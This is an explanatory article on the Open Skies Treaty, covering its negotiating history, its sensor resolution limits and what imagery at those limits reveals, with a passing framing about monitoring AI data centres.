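# Sensor resolution limits in the Open Skies Treaty and their use for monitoring AI facilities

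## What was the Open Skies Treaty?

The Treaty on Open Skies lets its parties, most of them European states, fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and take pictures of military forces and anything else below. Twenty-five states signed it in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, and it entered into force on 1 January 2002. In the preamble (Government of Canada, *Treaty On Open Skies*, 2002), the signatories said they aimed to make military activity more open, make arms control agreements easier to verify and help prevent crises.

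The parties settle technical and procedural questions by consensus in the Open Skies Consultative Commission, which meets in Vienna, where the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) is based. The United States withdrew from the treaty on 22 November 2020 and Russia on 18 December 2021, according to the Dutch government's *Treaty on Open Skies*. The OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission* lists 32 remaining parties, including Belarus and Ukraine. Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026) reports that in November 2026 European diplomats were ready to talk with Russia about reviving the treaty.

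The United States and Russia both had reconnaissance satellites, and most observers expected flights under the Open Skies Treaty to add little to what the two countries already knew about each other, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty*, a September 2000 briefing for the US Congress. Most of the other parties had no such satellites, and the flights were their first chance to gather hard information of their own. The treaty is also unusual because the parties agreed in advance to limit the images to a resolution sharp enough to reassure a neighbour but too coarse to reveal how a weapon works. States that wanted to monitor each other's AI data centres would have to strike a similar balance.

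### From Eisenhower's offer to the treaty

The idea behind the Open Skies Treaty predates spy satellites. At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the Soviet delegates that their two countries give each other a "complete blueprint of our military establishments" and allow each other's aircraft to photograph their territory. The stated aim was to calm the fear of surprise attack.

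The Soviet Union refused, and its leaders called the flights legalised espionage. In a speech quoted in *Open Skies* (Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues, 2004), Premier Nikolai Bulganin also told the Supreme Soviet, the country's parliament, that both countries were so large that either could hide whatever it liked, and that the plan left out forces on other states' territory. The United States was building up a network of bases abroad at the time.

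The charge of espionage had some basis. Dunay and colleagues, some of whom worked on the later treaty as negotiators or advisers, cite the argument that in 1955 the United States had the weapons for a nuclear strike on Soviet forces but lacked accurate targeting information, which aerial photographs would have supplied. They doubt that any American politician planned such an attack. Still, the United States would have learned far more from the exchange, because the Soviet Union was a closed society and the United States was not.

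From the 1960s, satellites gave the two superpowers much of what Eisenhower had wanted, and neither took up his proposal again until Soviet attitudes changed. In 1986, at a Stockholm conference on military confidence-building, Moscow accepted both aerial and ground inspections. On 12 May 1989, President George Bush proposed Open Skies again in a speech at Texas A&M University, partly to test the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of glasnost, or openness. Bush extended the offer to every member of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, as the Canadian prime minister, Brian Mulroney, had urged.

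Talks opened in Ottawa in February 1990, moved to Budapest that spring and then stalled, partly because the Soviet delegation wanted to close large areas to flights on grounds of national security. After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, the delegation gave way on condition that flights over Soviet territory use Soviet aircraft and sensors, so that nobody could bring in forbidden equipment. The other delegations would have preferred to fly their own aircraft but accepted. The treaty gave every party the same right, known as the taxi option, to insist on supplying the aircraft and sensors for flights over its territory.

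Nearly ten years passed between signature and entry into force. The treaty needed twenty ratifications, including those of every state obliged to accept eight or more flights a year. Russia, Belarus and Ukraine could therefore each delay it, and they did, reportedly because of the cost. Ukraine ratified in 2000 and the other two on 2 November 2001, and the treaty entered into force 60 days later, on 1 January 2002. In the meantime, the signatories made nearly 400 test flights, according to Dunay and colleagues.

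### Open territory, limited sensors

Under the treaty, each party opens its whole territory to observation flights by the others in exchange for the same access to theirs. A party may plan a flight over any point, including military bases and airspace normally closed to traffic. The host may object only on grounds of flight safety. Even then, it may propose a different height, route or time, but it may not prevent the other party from observing the site.

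In return, every party accepts limits on what the aircraft can record. An aircraft may carry only four kinds of sensor, each of a type that any party can buy commercially and each subject to a resolution limit. It may not carry equipment for intercepting radio signals.

The treaty defines ground resolution, its measure of image sharpness, as the smallest gap between two neighbouring objects at which a picture still shows them as two. A smaller figure therefore means a sharper picture. The parties later adopted a more exact working rule for cameras, which defines ground resolution as the width of the narrowest bar on a test target that an analyst can still see as separate. US officials quoted by the Congressional Research Service said the limits allow an analyst to tell a tank from a truck, but usually not one model of tank from another.

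| Sensor | What it records | Sharpest ground resolution allowed | At night | Through cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film cameras | Still photographs in black and white | 30 cm | No | No |
| Video cameras | Moving pictures, with a live display on board | 30 cm | No | No |
| Infrared line scanner | Heat given off by objects | 50 cm | Yes | No |
| Synthetic aperture radar | Radar echoes from the ground | 3 m | Yes | Yes |

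NATO and the Soviet Union agreed on these figures after long bargaining. Film cameras take most of the images. A framing camera takes one rectangular picture at a time, as an ordinary camera does, while a panoramic camera sweeps from side to side across the flight path. An aircraft may carry one panoramic camera and three framing cameras, one pointing straight down and one angled to each side. Together they may cover ground up to 50 kilometres away on either side. Analysts view overlapping photographs in pairs to see the height of objects as well as their outline.

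An infrared line scanner detects heat from objects below and builds an image line by line. It needs no daylight, which is why Western states wanted it for northern winters. The heat from a vehicle or factory can also show whether it is in use. Until the end of 2005, a party to the treaty could use a scanner only if both sides agreed.

Synthetic aperture radar sends radio pulses to one side of the aircraft and combines the echoes collected along the flight path into an image. It is the only one of the four sensor types that works in any weather. Its resolution of three metres is by far the coarsest, enough to show buildings, airports and ships but not to reliably pick out a single vehicle.

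### One flight, from notice to film

The state that conducts a flight is the observing party, and the state it flies over is the observed party. If Germany wants to fly over Ukraine, for example, it notifies Ukraine and all the other parties at least 72 hours before its team lands. The notice gives the arrival time, the names of the team members, the aircraft and the approximate length of the flight, but not the route. Ukraine must acknowledge the notice within 24 hours and say whether it will supply the aircraft itself, which is called the taxi option, or have Germany bring one.

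When the German team lands, Ukrainian officials check that the sensor openings are still covered, because nobody may record anything on the flight in. They may then inspect the aircraft and its sensors. Either side can also ask for a pass over a calibration target, a pattern of black and white bars on the ground that shows how sharp a camera's images are. The inspection must end at least four hours before the observation flight begins.

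The Germans hand over their mission plan, which gives the route and altitudes, at the airfield where the flight will start. A camera picks up finer detail from lower down, so the plan must keep the aircraft high enough for every sensor to stay within its resolution limit. Ukraine has four hours to accept the plan or propose changes. If the two sides cannot agree within eight hours, Germany may cancel the flight without using any of its yearly allowance.

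The flight can take off no sooner than 24 hours after the Germans submit the plan. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 72-hour waiting period gives a host enough time to suspend a sensitive exercise, while the 24-hour period is too short to conceal a large formation once the host knows the route. Dunay and colleagues are less sure about the 24-hour period, which they think is long enough to hide mobile equipment, though some surprise remains.

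Ukrainian monitors fly along, including one at each sensor control station. The aircraft flies straight from each point in the flight plan to the next. It may not circle over a site or repeatedly cross its own track at the same spot, so the observing party cannot linger over a single base. Air traffic controllers move other aircraft out of its way, because a change of altitude would change what the sensors can see. The crew may not transmit sensor data to the ground. The flight must end within 96 hours of the scheduled arrival, so that the host does not have to interrupt its own activities for long.

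After landing, the crew seals the exposed film in containers while both sides watch. If the observed party arranges the laboratory, technicians must develop the film within three days of the aircraft's arrival at its point of exit. If the observing party arranges it, they must do so within ten days of the aircraft leaving the country. The side that does not develop the film may send two officials to watch each step. Both parties receive a set of the pictures, and any other party may ask for copies. Both also sign a mission report, which the observing party sends to all the other parties within a week of leaving. Dunay and colleagues describe a typical visit as lasting five days, with the flight on the third.

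### How many flights

A party's passive quota is the number of flights it must accept in a year, and its active quota is the number it may conduct. The active quota can never exceed the passive one, so a state can observe others only if it accepts flights over its own territory. No party may use more than half of its active quota on flights over any one state, or take up more than half of that state's passive quota.

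Passive quotas roughly follow the size of a country. The United States had the highest quota, 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus, which shared one quota as a group. Germany, France, the United Kingdom and several others had 12 each, and Portugal had 2. Before the talks, American analysts had concluded that, with enough warning, the United States could receive one flight a week without endangering secret programmes, so Washington offered to accept 52 a year. The Soviet Union agreed to the same number after the coup. When it broke up, Russia offered 40, arguing that it was smaller, and the negotiators settled on 42.

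A flight also has a maximum length, which depends on the airfield where it starts. The maximum was 4,900 kilometres from Washington's Dulles airport, 5,000 from Kubinka, near Moscow, and 945 for Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg together. Each country must designate airfields so that flights from them can reach every part of its territory.

The parties divide up the active quotas each year, and the first distribution was well below the ceilings. In the opening years, no state had to accept more than 75 per cent of its passive quota, which meant 31 flights each for the United States and the Russia-Belarus group. Almost every party asked to fly over Russia or Ukraine. Only Russia and Belarus asked to fly over the United States, requesting four flights. The first distribution, in the Government of Canada text of the treaty, gave the United States eight flights over Russia and Belarus and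 one over Ukraine, which it shared with Canada. In all, the Russia-Belarus group was to receive 28 flights and conduct 26.

Flights under these quotas began in August 2002. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reported in its 2021 yearbook that more than 1,500 had taken place since the treaty entered into force.

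## How did the negotiators settle the resolution limits?

When the Open Skies talks began in February 1990, NATO wanted to allow many kinds of sensor with few limits on their resolution, while the Soviet Union wanted to allow only a few kinds of low-resolution sensor. At Christmas 1991, three months before the signing, the delegations still had not agreed on the sensors or their resolution. They were also arguing about which parts of a country an aircraft could observe.

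### The opening positions

In December 1989, NATO's foreign ministers agreed on a common position that would let aircraft carry almost any sensor except equipment for intercepting radio signals, which the Soviet side also wanted to ban. The position had been so hard to reach that the allies were reluctant to depart from it. The US Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991), a study for Congress written while the talks were at a standstill, reports that the Soviet delegation at first wanted to allow only cameras, built to a common standard.

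At the Budapest round in May 1990, Western states proposed a draft treaty with eleven kinds of sensor. The list appears in the history by Dunay and colleagues, published by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Besides film cameras, radar and several infrared sensors, the list included electro-optical cameras, which record an image on light-sensitive cells instead of film, and multispectral scanners, which record the ground in several bands of colour at once. Some of the devices took no pictures, such as an air sampler that could pick up radiation leaking from an underground nuclear test.

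| Subject | Soviet position | NATO position | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film cameras | 2 to 3 m in Ottawa, 30 cm in Budapest | 15 cm | 30 cm |
| Radar | None in Ottawa, 10 m in Budapest | 3 m | 3 m |
| Infrared sensors | None | Several kinds | Line scanners only, 50 cm |
| Electro-optical cameras | Opposed as a class | Allowed | Video cameras only, 30 cm |
| Air samplers, multispectral scanners and others | None | Allowed | None, unless all parties agree to add them |
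| Territory | Some areas closed for national security | All open | All open |

Both sides appealed to a joint statement from the Ottawa conference, which promised "maximum possible openness and minimum restrictions" on an equitable basis. The United States took openness to mean access to territory and a free choice of sensors, and equity to mean the same rules for everyone. The Soviet delegation thought openness should apply to the equipment and the images, which all parties should share. It took equity to mean that no state should learn more than another because it had better technology.

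### Cameras at 30 centimetres

According to *The Treaty on Open Skies*, an official US history (Clear and Block, 1999), the Soviet delegation in Ottawa would not accept cameras with a resolution finer than two to three metres, at which a tank is barely recognizable. Two months later, in Budapest, the delegation offered 30 centimetres, but NATO wanted 15. Soviet officials replied that 30 was enough for the treaty's purposes and that anything sharper would begin to harm their national security, and the treaty adopted their figure.

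The 30-centimetre figure predates the Open Skies talks. In 1984 and 1985, participants in the Vienna negotiations between NATO and the Warsaw Pact on cutting forces in central Europe regarded 30 centimetres as an adequate limit for aerial inspections. The evidence for this is weak, because UNIDIR's history relies on a private communication from a lieutenant colonel in Stockholm. The history also does not show that the Soviet delegation took its offer from the earlier talks, though such a precedent would help explain why the delegation went straight from metres to exactly 30 centimetres. The Vienna figure was a ground resolved distance, which counts one bar of a test target plus one gap. The rule that the Open Skies parties adopted in June 1992 counts only the bar, so an image at its 30-centimetre limit is about half as sharp as one at the Vienna limit.

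The treaty's goals, such as reducing tension, were so general that it was hard to say what resolution they required. Peter Jones, an analyst working for the Canadian government, suggested that the negotiators were moving towards an unstated standard. Under this standard, flights had to let a state quickly recognise a build-up of forces from the general types of vehicle in it, by day or night and in any weather. The Soviet side had not formally accepted the standard by 1991. Cameras with a resolution of 30 centimetres meet it in clear daylight. The 15-centimetre resolution that NATO wanted would presumably have added more information about each vehicle than about the size of the force.

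### Radar at three metres

The Ottawa statement had called for "equipment capable in all circumstances of fulfilling the goals of the regime", and NATO took this to include night and bad weather, when film cameras are useless. Fairness was also a concern, because a country with frequent low cloud would reveal less than a sunny one if aircraft carried only cameras.

The Soviet delegation accepted radar in Budapest, but at a resolution of 10 metres, while most NATO states thought three metres necessary. In August 1990, the US secretary of state, James Baker, and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed that the sensors as a set must be able to work in all weather, but they did not settle the radar resolution. The negotiators eventually adopted NATO's figure of three metres for radar, having already accepted the Soviet figure of 30 centimetres for cameras.

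NATO's success with radar was less valuable than it seems, because radar at three metres does not reliably pick out single vehicles. Under cloud or at night, the flights therefore fall short of the standard that Jones described. According to UNIDIR's history, the cameras had to be the system's main sensors.

American and Russian engineers also measured radar resolution differently. The American method, impulse response, measures how far the radar spreads out the echo from a single point. The Russian method, object separation, measures how far apart two metal reflectors must be to appear separate in the image. A resolution of 3 metres by the American method is about 5 metres by the Russian one, so the treaty text published by the Government of Canada gives the limit in both forms. If the Soviet offer of 10 metres followed the Russian method, the Soviet delegation came down from 10 metres to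 5, a smaller concession than going from 10 to 3.

The negotiators limited the radar's coverage as well as its resolution. The radar may record a strip no more than 25 kilometres wide, on one side of the aircraft at a time.

### Infrared and video

The Soviet Union had not offered any infrared sensor, but Western states insisted on one. Russia took over the Soviet seat when the Soviet Union broke up, and agreed to infrared line scanners with a resolution of 50 centimetres. This limit applies where neighbouring objects differ in temperature by three degrees Celsius, because a heat image separates two objects only if one is warmer than the other. A scanner that clearly shows a hot engine against cold ground could fail to show a parked truck that has cooled to the temperature of the tarmac.

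The Western draft of May 1990 had included a better infrared sensor, forward-looking infrared, which gives a live heat picture of the scene ahead. The negotiators chose line scanners, which were simple enough to show to inspectors, because more sophisticated devices might have passed valuable technology to the other side. The host's inspectors would examine every sensor on an aircraft before it flew, and the United States still restricted sales of advanced equipment to eastern Europe. The treaty also restricts line scanners to detecting the heat that objects themselves give off, so an aircraft may not light up the ground with an infrared lamp.

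Video cameras became a separate class because Russia objected to electro-optical sensors in general. UNIDIR's history attributes the objection to Russia's technical lag. American satellites had carried electro-optical sensors since the 1970s, while most Soviet and Russian imaging satellites still used film in the 1990s. The Soviet position may have hardened during the talks, since the Office of Technology Assessment lists electro-optical cameras among the equipment Moscow was willing to accept before the Budapest round.

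The compromise allowed video cameras with a live display, at the same 30-centimetre resolution limit as film. This gave Western states one type of the electronic sensors they wanted. They accepted the compromise because they could still propose other electro-optical cameras later.

### Equal equipment

The treaty requires every sensor to be commercially available. Without this rule, states under the same resolution limit could still be unequal, because one might reach 30 centimetres with an advanced camera that its neighbours could neither build nor buy.

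Several groups wanted such a rule, for different reasons. Eastern European governments worried that Western states had much better technology, so they asked for simple, standard equipment. Soviet officials complained that the United States meant to use its technical lead to collect information over other countries and "tuck it safely away". The United States wanted to protect its secrets from the foreign inspectors who would examine the sensors, so it preferred commercial models to classified ones. It also considered relaxing its trade restrictions so that eastern European states could buy the commercial models.

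The Office of Technology Assessment thought that the eastern Europeans might be harming their own interests. The United States and the Soviet Union already had powerful means of gathering intelligence and would lose little if the treaty allowed only simple sensors. Smaller states had no such means, and a more permissive treaty would have let them develop and eventually use advanced sensors. This argument is fair over the long run, but in 1990 the eastern Europeans had the weakest equipment of all the participants and would have needed years to catch up. Until then, allowing advanced sensors would have given the best images to the states that already had the most intelligence.

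The resolution limits also serve as minimum standards for aircraft that the host supplies under the taxi option. Without a minimum, a host that wanted to hide something could have supplied an aircraft with a poor camera. The United States and others therefore demanded that these aircraft carry every permitted type of sensor, working at the full resolution the treaty allows. Radar has a little leeway. Measured by the Russian method, its resolution may be no finer than five metres on any aircraft, and no coarser than six metres on one supplied by the host.

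### Closed areas

Agreeing on territory was at least as difficult as agreeing on sensors. NATO's position of December 1989 already included full access, which *Cooperative transparency* (Spitzer, 2019) lists among the elements that lasted into the treaty. The Soviet Union wanted to close some areas permanently for national security reasons and others temporarily, such as training grounds and space launch sites. In a March 1990 interview, a Soviet general said that the country still had "regions that are closed in the interests of preserving state secrets", and NATO particularly wanted to see those regions.

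Soviet negotiators later asked that aircraft stay at least 10,000 metres above nuclear power plants, chemical plants and densely populated areas. They presented this as a safety measure, but it would also have reduced what the cameras could see. A camera that resolves 30 centimetres from 3,000 metres resolves only about one metre from 10,000 metres, and cloud is more likely to block its view from that height. The demand would in effect have set a second, stricter resolution limit for places that the host chose.

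The Soviet Union wanted wider access than NATO did on one point. It asked for flights over the parties' military bases in other countries, such as the American bases in the Philippines. The United States refused because the Philippines controlled its own airspace and would not be a party to the treaty. The Soviet Union dropped the request late in the talks.

Even the Soviet Union's allies did not support closed areas. The final text relies on the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air traffic. Under these rules a state may declare airspace hazardous for reasons of flight safety, public safety or environmental protection, but not for secrecy. UNIDIR's history reports that many people thought closed areas were the most important question in the negotiation. When the US State Department explained the treaty to the Senate, it repeated four times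 that a party could not close an area for national security.

Accounts differ on when the Soviet Union agreed to open its whole territory. According to UNIDIR's history, Baker and Shevardnadze settled this at Irkutsk in 1990, in return for the taxi option. Clear and Block and the US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence both date the Soviet concession to the Vienna session of November 1991. The two ministers may well have agreed on the outline a year before the Soviet delegation acted on it. In July 1991 the Office of Technology Assessment still described the Soviet side as blocking most attempts at compromise, and the delegation became flexible only after the failed coup that August.

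According to the record, the Soviet Union gave up its closed areas in return for the right to supply the aircraft. The resolution limits were more loosely part of the same exchange. NATO had asked for sharp images of all territory, while the Soviet Union had wanted less detailed images and some areas excluded. The treaty opened all territory to imaging but limited cameras to the resolution the Soviet Union had proposed.

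A closed area hides everything inside it, including an army that nobody outside knows about, while a limit on resolution leaves the army visible and hides only the finer features of its equipment. Closed areas are therefore much worse for a neighbour who fears a surprise attack.

This difference became more important in 1990. In November, NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Before the signing, the Soviet Union had moved more than 57,000 pieces of equipment out of that area to places the treaty's inspectors had no right to visit. Satellites could observe the equipment there, but most of the parties had no satellites.

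Open Skies flights could reach the area east of the Urals, and according to UNIDIR's history, the affair made the agreement more important to NATO and eastern European states. NATO also relaxed its demands on sensor performance in this period, partly because the Soviet threat seemed smaller. Permission to fly over Siberia matters more for finding thousands of tanks there than the ability to see each one in fine detail.

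### Phasing in and adding sensors

The parties could phase in the full set of sensors. For the first three years after the treaty entered into force, a host that supplied the aircraft could offer fewer or coarser sensors, down to a single panoramic camera or a pair of framing cameras. The full set became compulsory on 1 January 2006, nearly fourteen years after the negotiators agreed on it.

The treaty also lets the Open Skies Consultative Commission admit new types of sensor or allow sharper versions of the existing ones. These decisions are not treaty amendments, so national parliaments do not have to ratify them. The commission works by consensus, however, so states that had accepted the limits to reach an agreement could be sure that nobody would change them without their consent. The parties have considered adding air samplers and multispectral scanners, both of which were on the Western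 list of May 1990.

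## What could be recognised at the permitted resolutions?

The treaty limits cameras to a ground resolution of 30 centimetres, but the parties did not agree on how to measure this until three months after they signed. The method they chose allows pictures only half as sharp as many participants had expected.

Article II of the treaty defines resolution as the minimum distance between "two closely located objects distinguishable as separate objects". It does not specify whether that distance is the gap between the objects or the distance between their centres. Ground resolved distance, the usual measure in aerial photography, includes the width of one bar of a test pattern and the gap beside it, whereas Decision 3, the parties' rule of June 1992, counts only the bar.

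A camera that can only just separate black bars 30 centimetres wide, painted on white concrete with 30-centimetre gaps between them, has a ground resolution of 30 centimetres under Decision 3, exactly at the limit. Its ground resolved distance is 60 centimetres, because that measure covers one bar plus one gap. A camera with a ground resolved distance of 30 centimetres could separate bars and gaps half as wide, and so distinguish four times as many patches in each square metre. Many people working on the treaty had hoped for that level of detail. According to UNIDIR's history, Decision 3 surprised many observers and disappointed many participants.

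The negotiators may have intended the coarser picture. UNIDIR's history bases this view on conversations with a member of the German delegation and a technical adviser to the group that worked on sensors. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence and Security Implications of the Treaty on Open Skies* (1993) also supports this view. It reports that the United States and its allies initially wanted analysts to be able to tell a tank from a truck, and that a ground resolved distance of 60 centimetres was enough for that. However, the committee wrote after Decision 3, so American officials may have described the aim with the result in mind.

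Decision 3 does have a practical advantage, because it roughly matches how people state the sharpness of digital images. To show two black bars as separate, a digital image needs about one pixel for each bar and one for the gap. Bars 30 centimetres wide need pixels about 30 centimetres wide, so an Open Skies photograph at the limit is roughly as sharp as a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels.

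### Five levels of interpretation

Image analysts distinguish five levels of knowledge about an object. Detection means finding that something is there. General identification means naming its class, such as truck or tank, and precise identification means naming a known type within the class, such as the T-72 tank. Description adds dimensions, layout and components. Technical analysis is the detailed study of a particular piece of equipment.

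UNIDIR's history reproduces a table, with origins in the 1950s, of the resolution each level requires. The three rows below give ground resolved distances in metres. A photograph at the Open Skies limit is sharp enough wherever the figure is 0.6 or higher.

| Target | Detection | General identification | Precise identification | Description | Technical analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.045 |
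| Aircraft | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Missile sites | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.045 |

An analyst can therefore identify the class of a vehicle, the type of an aircraft and the type of a missile site. The resolution needed for general identification of vehicles is exactly the treaty's limit, which fits the American account of its aim.

The original table does not specify its measure of resolution. UNIDIR infers in its history that the figures are ground resolved distances, because analysts in the 1950s worked only with film. If the figures were pixel widths instead, the Open Skies limit would correspond to 0.3 in the table, and an analyst could tell one model of tank from another. The Senate committee reported that analysts could not identify models of tanks or their equipment in images from the permitted cameras, which supports UNIDIR's reading.

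The same resolution limit protects small equipment much better than large equipment. In the full table, description of a surfaced submarine requires a resolution of 1 metre, so an analyst could determine its dimensions and layout from an Open Skies photograph. Description of rockets and artillery requires 5 centimetres.

### One tank at 30 centimetres

A T-72 tank has a hull about 7 metres long and 3.6 metres wide. At the treaty's resolution limit, its image is about 23 distinguishable patches long and 12 wide. This is enough detail to tell the tank, which has a turret in the middle of a broad hull, from a truck, which has a cab at one end and a long bed behind it. An analyst can count the tanks in a depot and notice on a later flight if half have gone.

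The bore of the T-72's gun is 12.5 centimetres, less than half the width of one patch. The barrel may appear as a faint line, but the line would look the same if the gun were a centimetre wider or narrower. UNIDIR's history gives the calibre of a tank's gun as an example of description, which for vehicles requires a ground resolved distance of 6 centimetres, ten times finer than the treaty allows. A tank's antenna is also too small, and *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime* (Spitzer, 2018) uses it as an example of the technical detail that the negotiators wanted to keep out of the pictures.

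Both sides had reasons to stop at this resolution. Soviet officers knew that American satellites could already take sharper pictures, but they did not want every party to the treaty to have them. Western officials worried that terrorists might use the images to plan attacks.

### Heat and radar echoes

At the permitted resolution, infrared images clearly show the outlines of aircraft and buildings. Unlike a photograph, they can also show that a parked truck's engine has been running. They can show how full a storage tank is, because fuel warms and cools more slowly than the air above it.

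UNIDIR's history includes an infrared image of an airport, taken shortly before midnight, that shows details an ordinary camera could not have captured at any resolution. Warm objects appear white. Underground heating pipes are visible, as are the small auxiliary engines that supply power to parked aircraft. One aircraft is much warmer than its neighbours, perhaps because it had recently left the nearby hangar.

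An infrared scanner can measure how warm a roof is, but it cannot see through it. The Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program's *Open Skies Pamphlet* (1995), which the US Defense Department produced for American industry, warned that heat could reveal how active a plant was and something about its production process. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *Open Skies Overflights* (1997), a bulletin for defence contractors, added that infrared sensors and radar could image through thin coverings such as canvas and wood. For infrared, this presumably means that the scanner detects a patch of the cover warmed by a hot machine below, not the machine itself.

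The Soviet Union had objected to infrared because it thought such images would help an enemy plan an attack. NATO wanted a resolution of 30 centimetres, and according to the Senate committee it accepted 50 because of this objection. Spitzer describes the figure as a compromise between the sharpness of cameras and what commercial infrared scanners could achieve from a height of about 1,000 metres. Both may have played a part. The parties made little use of infrared, so the evidence for what it reveals comes mostly from tests. Spitzer noted in 2018 that all flights so far had taken place in daytime and that a German aircraft still awaiting certification would be the first to carry a thermal camera alongside digital ones.

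Radar images take more skill to read than photographs. The brightness of a surface depends on how rough it is, what it is made of and which way it faces, so calm water looks black and metal looks bright. Outlines are fuzzier than in a photograph of the same resolution. Specialists told UNIDIR that a radar would need a resolution of 15 to 20 centimetres to show shapes as sharply as a photograph at 30 to 50 centimetres. The treaty's radar limit of 3 metres therefore puts radar even further behind cameras than the difference in resolution alone would.

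An airliner 40 metres long is about 13 patches long in a 3-metre radar image, enough for an analyst to recognise an aircraft and estimate its type from its dimensions. A tank covers about two patches by one and appears at best as a bright spot. But a full car park looks different from an empty one, and the Defense Department told companies in its pamphlet that radar could confirm whether large numbers of vehicles were present.

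The United States wanted to keep radar coarse because it feared that a sharper radar would pass sensitive technology to other parties, so the Defense Nuclear Agency had to develop one coarse enough to export. After early test flights, some participants doubted that the images contained enough information to justify the cost.

### How much more a sharper image shows

In *The Open Skies Treaty*, Heric, Lucas and Devine (1996) of the company Autometric tested how the usefulness of images grows with resolution. They used images that American aircraft had taken before the treaty existed. The main set came from a NASA jet that flew over Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana in April 1986, when B-52 bombers, KC-10 tankers and A-10 attack aircraft were on the ground. The jet's scanner recorded the base at 2.5 metres, and its film camera at better than 0.3 metres.

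The researchers made coarser versions of the scanner images by averaging neighbouring pixels. They showed a B-52, for example, at resolutions of 30, 20, 15, 10, 5, 2.5 and 0.3 metres. Experienced image analysts viewed the images from coarsest to sharpest and judged how useful each would be for the treaty's purposes. The researchers did the same with infrared images of Barksdale, starting from an original resolution of 3 metres, and with radar images of a Marine Corps air station in North Carolina, starting from about 5 metres.

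Images began to grow more useful at a resolution of about 10 metres, and their usefulness rose steeply as resolution improved to 0.3 metres, a pattern that Heric, Lucas and Devine call exponential. They concluded that about 10 metres is the coarsest resolution worth having for studying individual objects. At 0.3 metres, the analysts could classify aircraft, study paint schemes, and see people at work and small structural details. The analysts rated the infrared images as moderately valuable and the radar images as low in value, though the radar still showed small ships and their wakes.

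The study gives good reason to think that images become much more useful as resolution improves from metres to tens of centimetres, but its evidence on exactly how usefulness changes with resolution is weaker. The ratings were qualitative judgments, which the researchers compared with their prediction that sharper images would be more useful. The analysts also became more familiar with the scene as they worked, which may have helped them with the later, sharper images. No image had a resolution between 2.5 and 0.3 metres, the range that contains most of the thresholds for vehicles, so the study cannot show whether usefulness rises smoothly there or jumps at a certain point. The researchers also did not test infrared or radar at the treaty's limits, because they found no suitable images in time.

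### What the resolution figure leaves out

Resolution measures how close together two similar objects can be and still appear separate in an image. Detecting a single object is often much easier. The white lines on a football pitch are about 10 centimetres wide, but they are visible in satellite images with pixels of 70 centimetres. If grass reflects 10 per cent of the light and white paint reflects 70 per cent, a 10-centimetre line covers one-seventh of each pixel it crosses and raises that pixel's average reflection from 10 per cent to almost 19 per cent. This makes the pixel nearly twice as bright as its neighbours, and a row of such pixels is easy to see.

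The image shows that there is a line but not how wide it is, because a broader, greyer line would produce the same pixels. It also could not separate two lines 20 centimetres apart. The same applies to any narrow object that stands out strongly from its background, such as a bright pipe on dark soil. The treaty's limit refers to bars with a brightness ratio of only about 2.3 to 1, so it is a poor guide to the smallest object that would show up at higher contrast.

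The figure also does not cover height, which analysts calculate from overlapping photographs by measuring how far an object shifts between two views. In an example from UNIDIR's history, photographs at a scale of 1:100,000 give a building's position to within about 90 centimetres and its height to within about 135 centimetres. Two vehicles with similar outlines may be easy to tell apart by height.

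The angled cameras photograph buildings from the side, so they can show the inside of hangars with open doors, the space under roof overhangs, and transformers and power cables attached to walls. A camera pointing straight down would miss all of these.

Analysts' experience matters at least as much. They train for months on known objects and know what to expect at an airfield or a barracks. UNIDIR's history includes a satellite image of a military depot at Tiraspol in Moldova with a ground resolved distance of about 2 metres. According to the table of interpretation levels, this is too coarse even to detect a vehicle, yet military trucks could be recognised in the image, some of them towing artillery. In the Barksdale study, analysts identified aircraft by type from infrared images at 3 metres, although the table requires a much finer resolution. A B-52 has a wingspan of 56 metres and an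 unusual shape, and analysts would expect to find one at an American bomber base. The table is therefore a rough guide to what a given resolution reveals, and a state that relies on it to protect a secret may reveal more than it intended.

The treaty limits each sensor separately, but an analyst can combine their images. A computer can overlay an infrared image on a photograph to show which machine produced each patch of heat. It can also use a 30-centimetre black-and-white photograph to sharpen a 1-metre colour video image until it looks almost as sharp as the photograph. Some objects stand out only when images are combined. Comparing images from flights in different years reveals new buildings and other changes, although shadows and seasonal differences cause many false alarms.

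The colours a camera records can matter more than its resolution. In 2010 the parties allowed digital cameras that also record near-infrared light, which healthy leaves reflect much more strongly than dying ones. A vehicle hidden under cut branches may therefore be invisible in a black-and-white photograph but stand out in a near-infrared image at the same resolution.

A flight can also reveal less than the treaty's resolution figure suggests. Panoramic cameras reach that resolution only in a narrow part of their view. The camera on the former British aircraft covered a strip 12 kilometres wide from a height of about 850 metres, but only the middle of the strip was resolved at 30 centimetres. The angled cameras that Romania bought in 2019 resolve between 30 and 82 centimetres, depending on the distance. Trees and hills hide objects when the camera views them from a low angle. When cloud was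 lower than 800 to 1,000 metres, crews found it hard to fly below it without breaking the resolution limit.

### How sites prepared

Observation flights could pass over any American factory. A booklet by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which supplied the American inspectors and escorts, lists industrial sites and the White House among the places open to observation. Site managers could not refuse an overflight, though they could decide what to leave outdoors.

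The host knew the route about 24 hours before take-off, which Spitzer considers enough time to alert secret sites and cover sensitive equipment. A company could drive a prototype into a shed or interrupt an outdoor test, but it could not hide its buildings, power lines, ventilation systems, cooling ponds or car parks. Moving equipment at the last minute was also risky once infrared came into use, as the warm aircraft at the airport shows.

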